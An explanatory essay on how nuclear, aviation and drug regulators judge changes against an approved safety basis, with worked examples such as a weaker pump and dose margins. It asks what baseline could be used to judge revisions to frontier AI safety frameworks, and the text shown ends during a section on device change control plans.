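# The approved safety basis in change control, and what could serve as one for frontier AI safety frameworks

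## What is change control, and what is a frontier AI safety framework?

Change control is a procedure for deciding, before anyone makes a change, whether the operator may make it alone or needs someone else's approval. Nuclear plant operators and makers of aircraft and drugs all follow such procedures. To decide, someone compares the proposed change with a fixed description of what the plant or product should be.

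A frontier AI safety framework ("framework" for short) is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. When a developer revises its framework, outsiders want to know whether the new version is weaker than the old one. Licensed industries have decades of practice with similar questions, but they rely on having something suitable to compare a change with, and it is not obvious what that would be for a framework.

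### Replacing a pump

Suppose the operator of a nuclear plant wants to replace a pump with one that moves less water. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), which rewrote the rule on plant changes, works through almost the same case. The pumps in its example feed water to the steam generators after certain accidents, or when the reactor shuts down just as the plant loses its outside power supply. The plant's final safety analysis report (FSAR) gives their flow as 700 gallons a minute. The FSAR describes the plant, its design limits and its accident analyses; the operator submits it for the licence and updates it afterwards. Recent tests show that the pumps can deliver only 500 gallons a minute. The operator would prefer to accept the lower flow, either by keeping the old pumps or by fitting new ones of that capacity.

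The FSAR is the baseline here, meaning the fixed, identified description against which the operator compares the proposed change. The comparison has two steps.

The operator first screens the change to decide whether it affects the baseline in a way that calls for closer evaluation. Under the current rule, *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a modification counts as a "change" only if it affects a design function, the method of performing or controlling that function, or an evaluation demonstrating that the equipment will do its job. Most of what happens in a plant falls outside that definition, but a modification that lowers flow falls within it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for inspectors, *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), treats any reduction in the capability or performance of equipment as adverse, and an adverse change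 needs evaluation.

A change's cost or apparent size has little to do with whether it screens in. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), the American industry's handbook on the rule, gives two examples. In one, the operator replaces the bolts that hold a rupture disk, a part that bursts at a set pressure to relieve a system. The new bolts are made of a different material and have fewer threads, but they are as strong as the old ones and the disk still bursts at the same pressure, so the change screens out. In the other, the operator changes no hardware but moves its staff from eight-hour to twelve-hour shifts, so mid-shift inspection rounds come every six hours instead of every four. This change screens in because the accident analysis in the FSAR assumes that a broken high-energy pipe goes unnoticed for four hours at most.

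In the second step, evaluation, the operator tests the screened-in change against set criteria to decide whether it needs prior approval. For the pump, the operator works out which quantities in the plant vary with the lower flow and recalculates whether any of them would exceed a design limit on the barriers that hold in radioactive material. In the Commission's example, the analyses show that 500 gallons a minute is enough for every necessary function. The operator may therefore go ahead without a licence amendment, which is the form the regulator's prior approval takes. It must still keep a written evaluation giving its reasons and include a summary in a report sent to the regulator at least every 24 months. If the calculation had shown that a barrier limit would be exceeded, the operator would have needed an amendment before running the plant that way. It might also have needed one if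 it had switched to a new method of calculation to get an acceptable result.

So the operator approves the weaker pump, and the regulator learns of it later. The operator should already have satisfied itself, by ordinary engineering, that the new arrangement is safe. Change control then determines whether the regulator must review the change first. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the rule supplies "a threshold for regulatory review", and the final determination of safety is a separate matter. A change that needs approval may therefore be harmless, or even an improvement. People in the industry confused the two questions often enough that in 1999 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped calling changes that needed approval "unreviewed safety questions", because readers took the term for a finding about safety.

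### Describing a thing and justifying it

Baselines are common outside the nuclear industry, and most contain no argument about safety. *Configuration baseline*, from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), reproduces the definition in the international standard for quality management, which describes a baseline as approved information that fixes the characteristics of a product or service at a point in time and serves as the reference for later work. A signed and dated set of drawings would meet this definition.

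Engineers can change a baseline, but only through a formal procedure. SEBoK's *Baseline (glossary)* (2025), an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, defines the current configuration as the baseline plus approved changes. Similarly, the nuclear rule requires an operator to judge a new proposal against the FSAR and any revisions made since its last formal update, so the proposal is compared with the plant as it is now, not as it was when licensed. Someone must keep a record of these changes, because otherwise it becomes unclear what a new proposal would change.

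A safety basis is a baseline that also includes the analysis showing why the thing described is safe enough, and that an authority has accepted. The term comes from the US Department of Energy, whose contractors run nuclear facilities under different rules from those for power plants. In those rules, the Department of Energy (2013) defines a "documented safety analysis" as an analysis of the extent to which a facility can operate safely, including a description of the conditions, boundaries and hazard controls on which that judgement rests. The same document therefore contains both the description and the justification. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Safety Management* has a separate section on the department's approval of the safety basis.

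A power plant's FSAR is similar. Under the change rule, the "facility as described" in the FSAR includes the equipment, its design and performance requirements, and the evaluations, including their methods, that demonstrate the equipment will perform its intended functions.

The pump example shows why the additions matter. Suppose the plant's only document were a drawing marked "700 gallons a minute". The operator could see that the new pump's 500 is less than 700, but not whether 700 was the bare minimum for cooling the reactor, well above that minimum, or simply what the pumps on the market delivered when the plant was built. The operator needs the accident analysis to know that the plant requires no more than 500 and that the other 200 were margin.

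Acceptance means that someone other than the operator has judged the safety analysis adequate. The Commission said it allowed the change without an amendment because "the fundamental basis for the staff's initial safety conclusion is maintained". That reasoning depends on the regulator's staff having reviewed the operator's analysis at licensing and found it adequate. Later changes can then be checked for whether they disturb the grounds for that finding. If nobody had accepted the analysis, the operator could still compare the new pump with its own calculations, but it would be the only judge of whether those calculations were adequate.

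### What the developers publish

Frontier AI safety frameworks are much newer than change control. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more have joined them since. By December 2025, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The number more than doubled during 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

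The core of a typical framework is the capability threshold, a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a decision to stop. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds of some kind. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, has a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, the company calls for safeguards even during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

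Developers mostly promise to secure the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a stolen copy, and to guard against misuse of the deployed model with measures such as filters on what it will answer. Nine of the frameworks also include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

The frameworks also set governance rules, which cover how often the developer tests its models, who inside or outside the company oversees the process, and how the policy itself may change. All twelve companies include some provision for oversight and for updating the document. The frameworks otherwise vary a good deal. For instance, NVIDIA and Cohere put more weight on risks in particular fields of use than on catastrophe, and xAI and Magic rely far more than the others on scores in quantitative tests.

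An FSAR describes a particular plant, with a known site and known equipment, whereas a framework sets out what a developer intends to do about models, most of which it has not yet built. A framework is therefore more like a plant's operating procedures than its drawings. This difference does not by itself rule out a comparison with nuclear practice, because the change rule covers the procedures described in the FSAR as well as the equipment.

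The larger difference is that developers wrote these twelve documents themselves, and no regulator had to accept them before they took effect. Most risk management in the field remains voluntary, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second edition of the same assessment, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into legal requirements. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that they write themselves. Developers also revise their frameworks. At the time of METR's survey, Anthropic's policy had reached version 2.2, OpenAI's version 2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0.

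### Changing the practice and changing the text

Two quite different events go by the name of a change here, and arguments about frameworks easily slide from one to the other.

A developer can change what it does while its framework stays the same. For example, it might release a new model or relax the filter that stops a model from answering questions about pathogens. One can then ask whether the new conduct still fits the framework. Installing the new pump is a change of this kind, because the operator alters the plant and checks the alteration against a document.

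A developer can also change the document, for example by raising a threshold or deleting a promise to stop. This need not change any model, but from then on people will judge the developer's conduct against the new version.

In nuclear power, most changes are to equipment and the way people operate it. The regulator's definition of the facility also includes requirements and analyses, because an operator could otherwise avoid the procedure in two steps. It could first rewrite the analysis or performance requirement on paper, in its final safety analysis report (FSAR). Later it could make the physical change, compare it with the rewritten document, and find nothing to report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission described this loophole in 1999 and closed it by requiring evaluation of changes to methods and requirements even when no hardware changes. Purely editorial corrections to the FSAR remain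 exempt.

This works because the edited passage is one part of a larger structure, and the rest doesn't change. If an operator wants to replace 700 with 500 in the report, the accident analyses, the barrier limits and the regulator's earlier conclusion stay in place, and the operator checks the new sentence against them.

Disputes about frameworks are usually about the text. When a developer issues a new version, it changes the document that would ordinarily serve as the baseline. The new version can still be compared with the old. It loosens the commitment if it permits conduct that the old text ruled out, and tightens it in the reverse case. Suppose a framework calls for dangerous-capability tests on every new model before release, and a revision calls for them only on models that the developer considers substantially more capable than the last. The wording of the revision plainly loosens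 the commitment.

But the developer may still test every model as before, in which case comparing the revision with its practice shows no change. Or it may have stopped testing the minor models a year earlier, so the revision only brings the text into line with a lapse that nobody outside had noticed. The tests on minor models may also never have been informative, so that dropping them would be equivalent to going from 700 gallons to 500. Establishing that would require a counterpart to the accident analysis, a document showing how much testing is enough and why, preferably one accepted by somebody other than the developer. A reader who goes back three versions instead of one may also find that the framework has loosened through steps that each looked trivial.

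Whether an edit counts as a weakening can therefore depend on whether it is compared with the old wording, the actual practice, an underlying safety analysis or an earlier version. Which of these, or what else, should be the basis for comparison?

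## How is a change measured against a nuclear plant's safety analysis report?

The regulation on plant changes, known as 10 CFR 50.59 from its place in the federal code, requires operators of American nuclear plants to compare a change with the current state of the final safety analysis report (FSAR). The Atomic Energy Commission issued the first version of the regulation in 1962. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), rewrote the regulation's tests in 1999 after several years of dispute with the industry over their meaning, and the 1999 tests were still in force in July 2026.

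### What the FSAR covers

The FSAR gives the functions each system in the plant must perform and the ranges within which the important quantities must stay. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed the present rule in 1998, it described the accident analyses as deliberately pessimistic. The analyst typically assumes that temperatures and flow rates are at their worst permitted values, that instruments have drifted, and that, in addition to the accident itself, the single piece of equipment whose loss would do the most damage fails.

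Before granting the licence, the NRC's staff review the analyses and sometimes redo them, for instance by calculating the radiation dose after an accident themselves. They record why they found each analysis acceptable in a separate document, the safety evaluation report. In the 1999 rulemaking, a few commenters wanted to add that document and others like it to the baseline, but the NRC declined. An operator may consult the staff's reasoning to understand what a change would do, but it has to compare the change only with the FSAR.

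Some of the limits that come out of these analyses are technical specifications, the limits of most immediate importance to public safety. They are part of the licence, so the operator cannot change any of them without a licence amendment. 10 CFR 50.59 governs changes to what is in the FSAR but not in the licence.

The "facility as described" includes requirements and methods of evaluation as well as equipment, and the rule can cover a part that the FSAR never mentions. The Commission gives the example of a pump's bearings. The FSAR may not mention them, but it describes what the pump must do, so an operator who wants different bearings has to check whether they affect the pump's performance.

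The rule also covers procedures, including the operator actions and response times assumed in the accident analyses. It applies to tests and experiments that would run equipment outside its design bounds or in a way that conflicts with the analyses. It does not cover job titles or reporting lines, and quality assurance programmes and emergency plans have their own change rules.

### What counts as a change

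The 1998 draft defined a change as any modification, addition or removal. Commenters objected that even a trivial addition to a plant would then need a full evaluation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed and added the qualification about design functions. Without it, screening would exclude few changes from full evaluation.

Taking a pump out of service to repair it is not a change under the rule, but the Commission said that leaving it out of service for a long time is hard to distinguish from removing it. Fitting an equivalent replacement is not a change either, but fitting one whose characteristics differ from those in the FSAR may be.

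An operator could also try to influence the result by how it groups its modifications. If one modification makes an accident worse and an unrelated one makes it milder, their effects might cancel out when evaluated together, and neither modification would reach the regulator. In 1998 the Commission called this an inappropriate use of the rule, but it allowed an operator to treat two modifications as one change if the first makes the second necessary.

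### The eight criteria

Once a change has screened in, the operator needs a licence amendment if the change would alter the technical specifications or meet any of eight criteria. The table paraphrases the criteria from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's current text.

| The operator needs an amendment if the change would | What the FSAR supplies for the comparison |
|---|---|
| 1. make an accident more than minimally more frequent | the accidents already evaluated |
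| 2. make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely | the malfunctions already evaluated |
| 3. make the consequences of an accident more than minimally worse | the consequences of those accidents |
| 4. make the consequences of a malfunction more than minimally worse | the consequences of those malfunctions |
| 5. make a new type of accident possible | the types of accident already evaluated |
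| 6. make a malfunction with a new result possible | the results already evaluated |
| 7. exceed or alter a design limit on a barrier that holds in radioactive material | the limits it describes |
| 8. depart from a method of evaluation | the methods it describes |

All eight refer to the FSAR. The first six concern accidents or malfunctions "previously evaluated" in it, and the last two concern limits and methods "described" in it. For example, no one can decide whether an accident is of a new type unless someone has already listed the old types.

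The Commission narrowed that criterion in its 1999 notice. A new way of starting an accident that has already been analyzed does not count as a new accident, though it may make the analyzed one more frequent. A new accident must also be credible under the assumptions of the original analysis, so a scenario that needs several independent failures at once does not qualify.

The test for malfunctions used to be whether the change could cause one "of a different type". The Commission replaced "type" with "result" because its reviewers had generally assumed that a component failed, without asking why, and then looked at how the plant responded. If a new valve can fail for a new reason but the plant responds as the FSAR predicts, the original review still holds. A new connection between two duplicate sets of equipment is more troublesome because the analysis may have treated them as independent,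 and the connection might allow a single fault to disable both.

The last two criteria replaced an older test, whether a change reduced the "margin of safety as defined in the basis for any technical specification". People had disagreed for years about what this meant because the rule did not define the margin or the basis. The Commission decided to protect margin indirectly, in the two places it considered most important. One is the gap between a barrier's design limit and the point at which the barrier would fail, and the other is the conservatism built into the calculations.

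The barriers at a power reactor are generally the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor coolant system and the containment building. An operator may use up spare capacity elsewhere in the plant as long as the barriers stay within their limits. In one of the Commission's examples, a cooling system delivers 400 gallons a minute, of which 100 go to the seals of the reactor coolant pumps and 300 to heat exchangers that remove leftover heat from the reactor. New seals need 125, leaving 275 for the heat exchangers. If the analysis shows that 275 is enough to remove the heat within the required limits, the change does not need approval under this criterion. An operator does need approval to change the barrier limits themselves, even to make one more cautious, because the Commission regards any alteration to them as a fundamental change to the design.

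The criterion on methods can apply even when nothing in the plant changes. Suppose the FSAR's earthquake analysis uses a damping value of 0.5 per cent, which represents how quickly vibrations in the pipes die away. The operator wants to use 2 per cent. The higher value lowers the calculated stresses, so the same pipes appear to have more margin. The operator needs approval for this unless the NRC has already approved a method that uses 2 per cent and the operator adopts that method with all its other assumptions.

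The Commission distinguished methods from inputs. An operator that installs a different instrument may use that instrument's uncertainty in the calculation, because the uncertainty is a fact about the plant. It then judges the change by the other seven criteria. If the operator stops accounting for instrument uncertainty, it has changed the method.

As with the weaker pump, the criteria determine whether a change needs the regulator's approval, not whether it is safe. Thompson (1997), then acting head of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff, made this point in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, a paper to the commissioners who vote on the agency's rules. According to the NRC, some operators had concluded that a change they had found safe could not need approval. By that reasoning, the regulator would review only changes the operator already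 thought unsafe, which the operator would presumably not propose.

### How the baseline moves

The rule uses the FSAR "as updated", so the baseline changes as the plant does. The operator has to leave a record when it changes the baseline, and without that requirement the changing baseline would be a weakness.

As with the weaker pump, the record includes written evaluations and reports made at least every 24 months. The operator keeps records of plant changes until the licence ends, and records of procedure changes and tests for five years. These duties do not cover changes that were screened out, so a mistake in screening leaves fewer records.

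A separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.71(e), requires the operator to update the FSAR periodically. Each update must show the effects of all changes to the plant and procedures described in the FSAR, of analyses supporting approved amendments, of the operator's evaluations under 10 CFR 50.59, and of any new safety analyses that the NRC has requested. The update does not cover amendments that the operator has requested but not received. The FSAR does not include the 10 CFR 50.59 evaluations themselves.

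In 1999, two commenters feared they would have to search every past evaluation for the most cautious result and use that as the baseline. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said they would not. It wanted a complete and accurate description of the existing plant, and nobody needed to revisit an earlier change that had not made any part of the final safety analysis report (FSAR) inaccurate.

In 1997 no established policy or guidance covered operators that wanted to delete information they considered unimportant from the safety analysis report. The staff's position at the time, according to Thompson, was that operators could remove material only as a direct result of a change to the plant or its procedures. Otherwise an operator could shrink the baseline, and so reduce the set of future changes that needed evaluation, without changing the plant.

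### What is a "minimal" increase?

The nuclear criteria, like AI frameworks, use vague words. Four of the eight criteria depend on whether an increase is "more than minimal", and the NRC and the industry spent much of 1998 and 1999 arguing about what that meant.

The earlier rule had required approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". After the Millstone Unit 1 plant was found in 1995 to have been refuelling outside its design basis, the staff reviewed how operators were applying the rule. They settled on a strict reading, which Thompson explained as requiring approval if it was uncertain whether an accident had become more probable, or if there was any increase in the radiological consequences reported in the FSAR. The industry's guidance was more lenient, and the staff warned that operators who followed it on consequences could face enforcement action.

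The strict reading was faithful to the rule's wording but difficult to apply, because operators had to prove that an increase in probability was impossible even when they had no reason to expect one. By 1998 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted that the threshold was too low. Its main argument was based on how it had licensed the plants. Reviewers had sorted accidents into broad classes of frequency, such as events expected about once a year and events not expected in the life of the plant. They had usually assumed equipment failures without estimating the likelihood of those failures. They would not have noticed a very small increase in probability, so such an increase could hardly undermine their conclusion.

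The commissioners therefore told the staff to allow "minimal" increases, and specified that minimal should mean more than negligible. The industry's guidance already allowed increases too small or uncertain to detect, and one commissioner, Edward McGaffigan, wrote that "minimal" was meant to allow operators more than that.

In *Plans for Final Rule*, Travers (1999), the staff's executive director, conceded in February that nobody could in practice tell "negligible" from "minimal" in a qualitative evaluation. The staff had looked for a number that would work for all accidents and malfunctions but had not found a meaningful one. At a briefing in March, the commissioners asked for a clearer definition of "minimal". In *Final Rule*, Travers (1999) reported in May that the staff had then met the Nuclear Energy Institute, whose members had to apply the word, and that the institute had nothing more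 definite to offer than its existing guidance.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the word "minimal" in the notice it published that October and explained how to apply it. An increase in the frequency of accidents is more than minimal only if it is discernible and attributable to the change. A change always needs approval if it moves an accident into a higher-frequency class, and may need approval even if the accident stays in the same class, because the classes are wide.

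Under the notice, a change does not raise the likelihood of a malfunction more than minimally if the equipment still meets its design requirements, including the earthquake and wind loads it must withstand. Replacing a motor-operated valve with an air-operated one would normally pass. A change would fail if it pushed the stress in a pipe above the value the engineering code allows, or if it broke a specific commitment to keep duplicate equipment separate.

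Some commenters had complained that the standard was too vague, and it still left a good deal to judgement on frequency. But engineers who disagreed about what counted as "minimal" could at least agree on what they were comparing, because the safety analysis report described the particular accident and recorded its frequency class and design requirements.

### A worked example: radiation doses

Consequences were easier to handle because the FSAR gives them as numbers. The 1998 proposal offered three ways to define a minimal increase in radiation dose. The first was a flat 0.5 rem. The second was a sliding scale that allowed smaller increases as a plant approached its limit. The third allowed a change to use up no more than 10 per cent of the margin between the current dose and the limit. Most commenters preferred the third, though some wanted 20 per cent, or to be free to go all the way to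 the limit. The Commission refused to allow increases all the way to the limit, because an operator could then use up the whole margin before the regulator had a chance to check its work.

If *D* is the dose now calculated for an accident and *L* is the regulatory limit, the largest increase that counts as minimal is

0.1 × (*L* − *D*).

For some accidents, the NRC's Standard Review Plan, which contains the criteria its staff use to review plants, also sets a guideline below the limit. The new dose must normally stay within that guideline as well.

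For example, the limit on the dose to control room operators after a loss-of-coolant accident is 5 rem. If the dose calculated in the FSAR is 4 rem, the remaining margin is 1 rem, so the allowance is 0.1 rem. A ventilation change that raised the dose to 4.5 rem would increase it by five times the allowance. The company running the plant would have to ask for approval, even though 4.5 rem is within the limit.

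Whether a change needs approval depends on the plant's starting point as well as the result. For an accident while handling fuel, the limit on the thyroid dose at the edge of the site is 300 rem and the guideline is 75. In one of the notice's examples, a change would raise a plant's dose from 50 rem to 70. The plant's remaining margin is 250 rem and it may use a tenth of that, or 25 rem, so it can make the 20 rem increase without approval. In another example, the dose would rise from 25 rem to 65. That plant's margin is 275 rem, which allows an increase of 27.5, so it needs approval for the 40 rem increase. The second plant needs approval even though its final dose would be lower, because it would move further from what the regulator last had reason to believe about it.

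As some commenters noticed, this has the awkward consequence that an operator may need approval to undo its own improvement. A plant that cuts its calculated dose from 65 rem to 25, for example, needs approval to return to 65.

The opposite worry is that a plant could approach its limit in small steps. Each change may use up to a tenth of the remaining margin, so the control-room dose would never reach the limit, but it could rise from 4 rem to 4.1, then to 4.19. Seven changes that each used their full allowance would take it past 4.5 rem, the figure that needed approval when the operator proposed it in one step. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was concerned about this in 1998 and proposed that operators describe each change's effect on doses and probabilities when they updated the FSAR, so that its staff could follow the total. Many commenters called this burdensome, and the Commission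 dropped it from the final rule, reasoning that the existing duty to update the FSAR and the specific limits it had adopted were sufficient. Someone who compared successive editions of the FSAR could still see the dose rising, but 10 CFR 50.59 does not require the operator to make that comparison.

The arithmetic also works only if the operator calculates both doses by the same method. If the operator changes the method, the criterion on methods applies even if the increase in dose is small.

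### Newer reactors and the 2026 proposals

On March 30, 2026, the NRC published Part 53, a new set of licensing rules meant to suit any reactor technology, including advanced designs that differ greatly from existing plants. Its provision on changes to methods, section 53.1550, still starts from the methods in the FSAR. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, an operator under Part 53 may adopt a new method on its own if the results are conservative or essentially the same, or if the NRC has already approved the method for that use. Both routes also exist under 10 CFR 50.59. Part 53 adds another, for methods the operator can use under an NRC-approved industry code or standard.

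The July proposal would amend 10 CFR 50.59. It is part of a package that the NRC (2026) called its most comprehensive modernisation of reactor licensing in decades. The package follows a May 2025 presidential order to overhaul the agency's regulations. The public had until August 31 to comment, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

One amendment addresses the problem that the staff could not solve in 1999. An operator could calculate a change's effect on the plant's overall risk to show that it made an accident or malfunction no more than minimally more likely. For existing reactors, the measures would be the frequencies of core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material. The operator's risk model would have to cover the change fully, and the NRC must have accepted the model in an earlier application. The change would also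 have to preserve safety margins and the plant's layers of protection. Operators could still use qualitative judgement if they preferred. The Commission rejected a similar idea in 1999 because 10 CFR 50.59 dealt with a fixed list of design accidents, while the risk models included more severe ones. The NRC now argues that the models have matured.

The other amendment would loosen the criterion on methods. The NRC says that many FSARs contain old methods, and that operators may need a licence amendment to use more accurate ones, which discourages them from switching. Under the proposal, an operator could set up a programme to test its computer models against evidence and measure their uncertainty. If the NRC approved the programme for a particular method, the operator could replace that method without further approval, provided the new one met the programme's standards.

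The case for this is strongest for new designs, because much of the data on them will come only after they start running, and they would otherwise need repeated reviews as their models improved. But a more accurate method can also remove pessimism that the original reviewers relied on, and the 1999 criterion existed partly to keep that pessimism in place. The operator would still compare its equipment and barrier limits with the FSAR, but for the methods covered by such a programme, it would compare a new model with an approved procedure for choosing models.

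## What do aircraft, drug and device makers measure changes against?

A nuclear plant's safety analysis report describes one plant. Aircraft, drug and device makers sell many copies of each approved product, so their baselines describe a model, a recipe or a piece of software. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft models, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs and medical devices.

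### Aircraft: the type design

The baseline for an aircraft model is its type design. Section 21.31 of Title 14 in the online US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) lists its contents. Drawings and specifications define the product's configuration and design features, and information on dimensions, materials and processes defines its structural strength. The airworthiness limitations, a section of the maintenance instructions, cover matters such as when to inspect or replace a part. The type design also includes any other data needed to judge "by comparison" whether later products of the same type are airworthy. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *21.A.31 Type design* has nearly the same list, with the same clause about comparison.

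The manufacturer must be able to build from this description, and the FAA must be able to check an aircraft against it. Before presenting an aircraft for official tests, the applicant must show that the materials, parts and assembly conform to the type design. The applicant may not then alter the aircraft before the FAA receives it, because otherwise the FAA would be testing something other than what it was asked to approve.

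The applicant submits the type design, along with test reports and calculations meant to show that the aircraft meets the airworthiness standards. The FAA examines the design and completes its own tests and inspections. It must find that the aircraft meets the standards, or that other features provide an equivalent level of safety where it falls short. It must also find that nothing about the aircraft makes it unsafe for its category. It then issues a type certificate, which covers the type design, the operating limitations and the regulations with which the FAA recorded the aircraft's compliance.

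An aircraft manufacturer needs some kind of approval for every change to a type design, whereas a nuclear operator can decide for itself that a weaker pump needs no approval. For minor changes, the manufacturer can get this approval through a method acceptable to the FAA before sending the agency any data.

According to the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a change is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major, apart from some special provisions on noise. The FAA names the properties that matter and the manufacturer works out whether a change affects them, so the FAA does not need to list every possible change.

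Suppose a manufacturer wants to replace an aluminium bracket with a steel one of the same shape. This is a change to the type design, because the drawings specify aluminium. One bracket a few grams heavier would probably have no appreciable effect on weight or balance, but the same substitution throughout the tail might. Although "appreciable" is no more precise than the nuclear rule's "more than minimal", engineers can calculate the effect from the weights of the old and new brackets and their positions in the approved drawings.

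The definition of a minor change does not distinguish improvement from deterioration. A change that makes a wing appreciably stronger or weaker is major. A stronger wing is often heavier, so improving one property may worsen another. Noise is simpler, and there the regulation does consider direction. A voluntary change counts as an "acoustical change" only if it may make the aircraft louder.

The FAA also accounts for small changes that together amount to a large one when it decides whether a modified aircraft must meet today's airworthiness standards or may keep to older ones. A manufacturer can generally keep to the older standards if the change is not significant, but the FAA judges significance in the context of all previous relevant design changes. The nuclear rule has no equivalent step, so an operator can evaluate each small increase in dose separately. An aircraft change is automatically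 significant if the assumptions used to certify the aircraft no longer hold. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to repeat substantially the whole investigation, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate.

### Drugs: the approved application

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States submits a new drug application (NDA), which describes the drug, how the company makes and tests it, and the evidence that it is safe and effective. Once the FDA has approved the NDA, the company must notify the agency of each change in "each condition established" in it, except for variations the NDA already allows, according to the eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*.

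As in aviation, the regulation lists the properties that matter. The company must consider whether a manufacturing change could harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency, as these relate to safety or effectiveness. The greater the potential for harm, the earlier the company must tell the FDA, and for the most serious changes it must wait for approval before distributing the drug.

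It can be hard to tell which statements in an application are "conditions". An application may run to many volumes, and much of the text explains how the company developed its process. If every number were binding, the company would have to report changes that make no difference to the drug. If the company chose which numbers were binding, it could leave out important ones.

Regulators and drug companies agree on common technical guidelines through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its Q12 guideline, *Technical and regulatory considerations for pharmaceutical product lifecycle management* (2019), addresses this problem with "established conditions", the parts of an application that bind the company on manufacturing and quality. The company proposes them and the regulator approves them. The company must report any change to an established condition. The remaining material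 supports the application but doesn't bind the company in the same way.

Suppose an application states that the company dries a powder at 60 °C for 40 minutes, and that the powder must then contain less than 2 per cent moisture. If only the moisture limit is an established condition, the company may dry the powder at 55 °C for longer without reporting it, but it must report raising the limit to 3 per cent. If the temperature and time are also established conditions, it must report changes to them.

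The FDA had hoped that established conditions would reduce the background information cluttering drug applications. But while the guideline was still a draft, the Citeline trade press article *Why 'Established Conditions' CMC Approach Could Generate More Supporting Information, Not Less* reported early signs that the approach would add clutter of its own, because the agency would want new information about the conditions left off the list. This is hard to avoid, because a regulator needs some evidence that the drying temperature does not matter before it agrees that the temperature need not bind the company. Even a short list of binding parameters therefore depends on a good deal of analysis.

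The drug regulation also makes it harder to relax some quality controls than to tighten them. A company may add a test to a quality specification, or improve its controls, and start distributing the drug as soon as the FDA receives notice. It generally needs approval before it relaxes a specification. But it may relax a limit or drop a test on 30 days' notice if it does so to match an official compendium, a published book of drug standards.

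### Labeling: strengthening and weakening a warning

The same difference in treatment applies to the drug's labeling, the approved text that tells doctors and patients how to use it. Most changes to this text, including any that weaken a warning, need the FDA's approval before the company distributes the drug with the new wording. But a company with newly acquired information about a danger may add or strengthen a warning as soon as the FDA receives its submission, and the FDA reviews the wording afterwards. The company may use the same route to add or strengthen a dosage instruction meant to make the drug safer to use, or to delete a false or unsupported claim that the drug works.

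Patients keep taking the drug while the FDA reviews a change. If a new danger is real, they are better off having the warning during the review. If a company wants to remove an unnecessary warning, patients can usually manage with the more cautious text for a few more months.

A company can't add whatever warnings it likes, however, since too many may hide the important ones or discourage people from taking a drug they need. The evidence that the drug causes the problem has to meet the FDA's standard. The company also generally needs prior approval to change the Medication Guide for patients or the highlights at the start of the labeling, even if the new wording is stronger.

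Applying the rule requires telling a stronger warning from a weaker one. A hypothetical drug's approved labeling might read: "Test liver function before the first dose and every 3 months. Stop treatment if the enzyme level exceeds 3 times normal." The company might propose any of these revisions.

| Proposed wording | Compared with the approved text | May the company use it at once? |
|---|---|---|
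| "... and every month." | Stronger, because it rules out waiting three months | Yes, if new evidence supports it |
| "... and every 6 months." | Weaker, because it permits a longer wait | No |
| "... and regularly." | Weaker, because "regularly" could mean once a year | No |
| "... and every month. Stop treatment if the enzyme level exceeds 5 times normal." | Stronger on testing, weaker on when to stop | Not the second sentence |

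Anyone can work out these answers from the text with little medical knowledge. Suppose instead that the approved labeling had read "Monitor liver function as appropriate", and the company wanted to change it to "Monitor liver function periodically". The new wording seems to require at least some tests, which a doctor might previously have thought unnecessary. But a doctor who used to test frail patients every week, because that was appropriate for them, might now think twice a year was enough. The company could call the revision stronger and a critic could call it weaker, and the approved text would not show who was right.

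The approved labeling is exact in two ways. The FDA has approved one identified wording, so any change to it can be detected. The wording also has to be specific enough to show which of two versions is stricter. "Monitor as appropriate" is exact only in the first way. The company could still recognisably strengthen it by replacing it with "test every 3 months", but could not safely rely on the faster route to replace it with another vague phrase.

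The nuclear rule has no such exception for barrier limits, so an operator needs approval even to tighten one. But a company can usually strengthen a warning without disrupting anything else on the label.

### AI-enabled devices: the predetermined change control plan

A fixed description is awkward for software that its maker expects to keep improving. If a company retrains the AI model in a medical device every few months, the approved version soon goes out of date. If every significant update needed approval, the company would spend much of its time applying for it.

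The drug regulation partly addresses this kind of problem. A company may submit a protocol describing the tests it will run on a certain type of manufacturing change and the results it must achieve. If the FDA approves the protocol, the company may later be able to make such changes with less notice.

In December 2022 Congress went further for devices. Under the U.S. Code, a company does not need a new submission for a change that is consistent with a "predetermined change control plan" that the FDA has already approved. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company cannot use the plan to promise to fix an unsafe device later.

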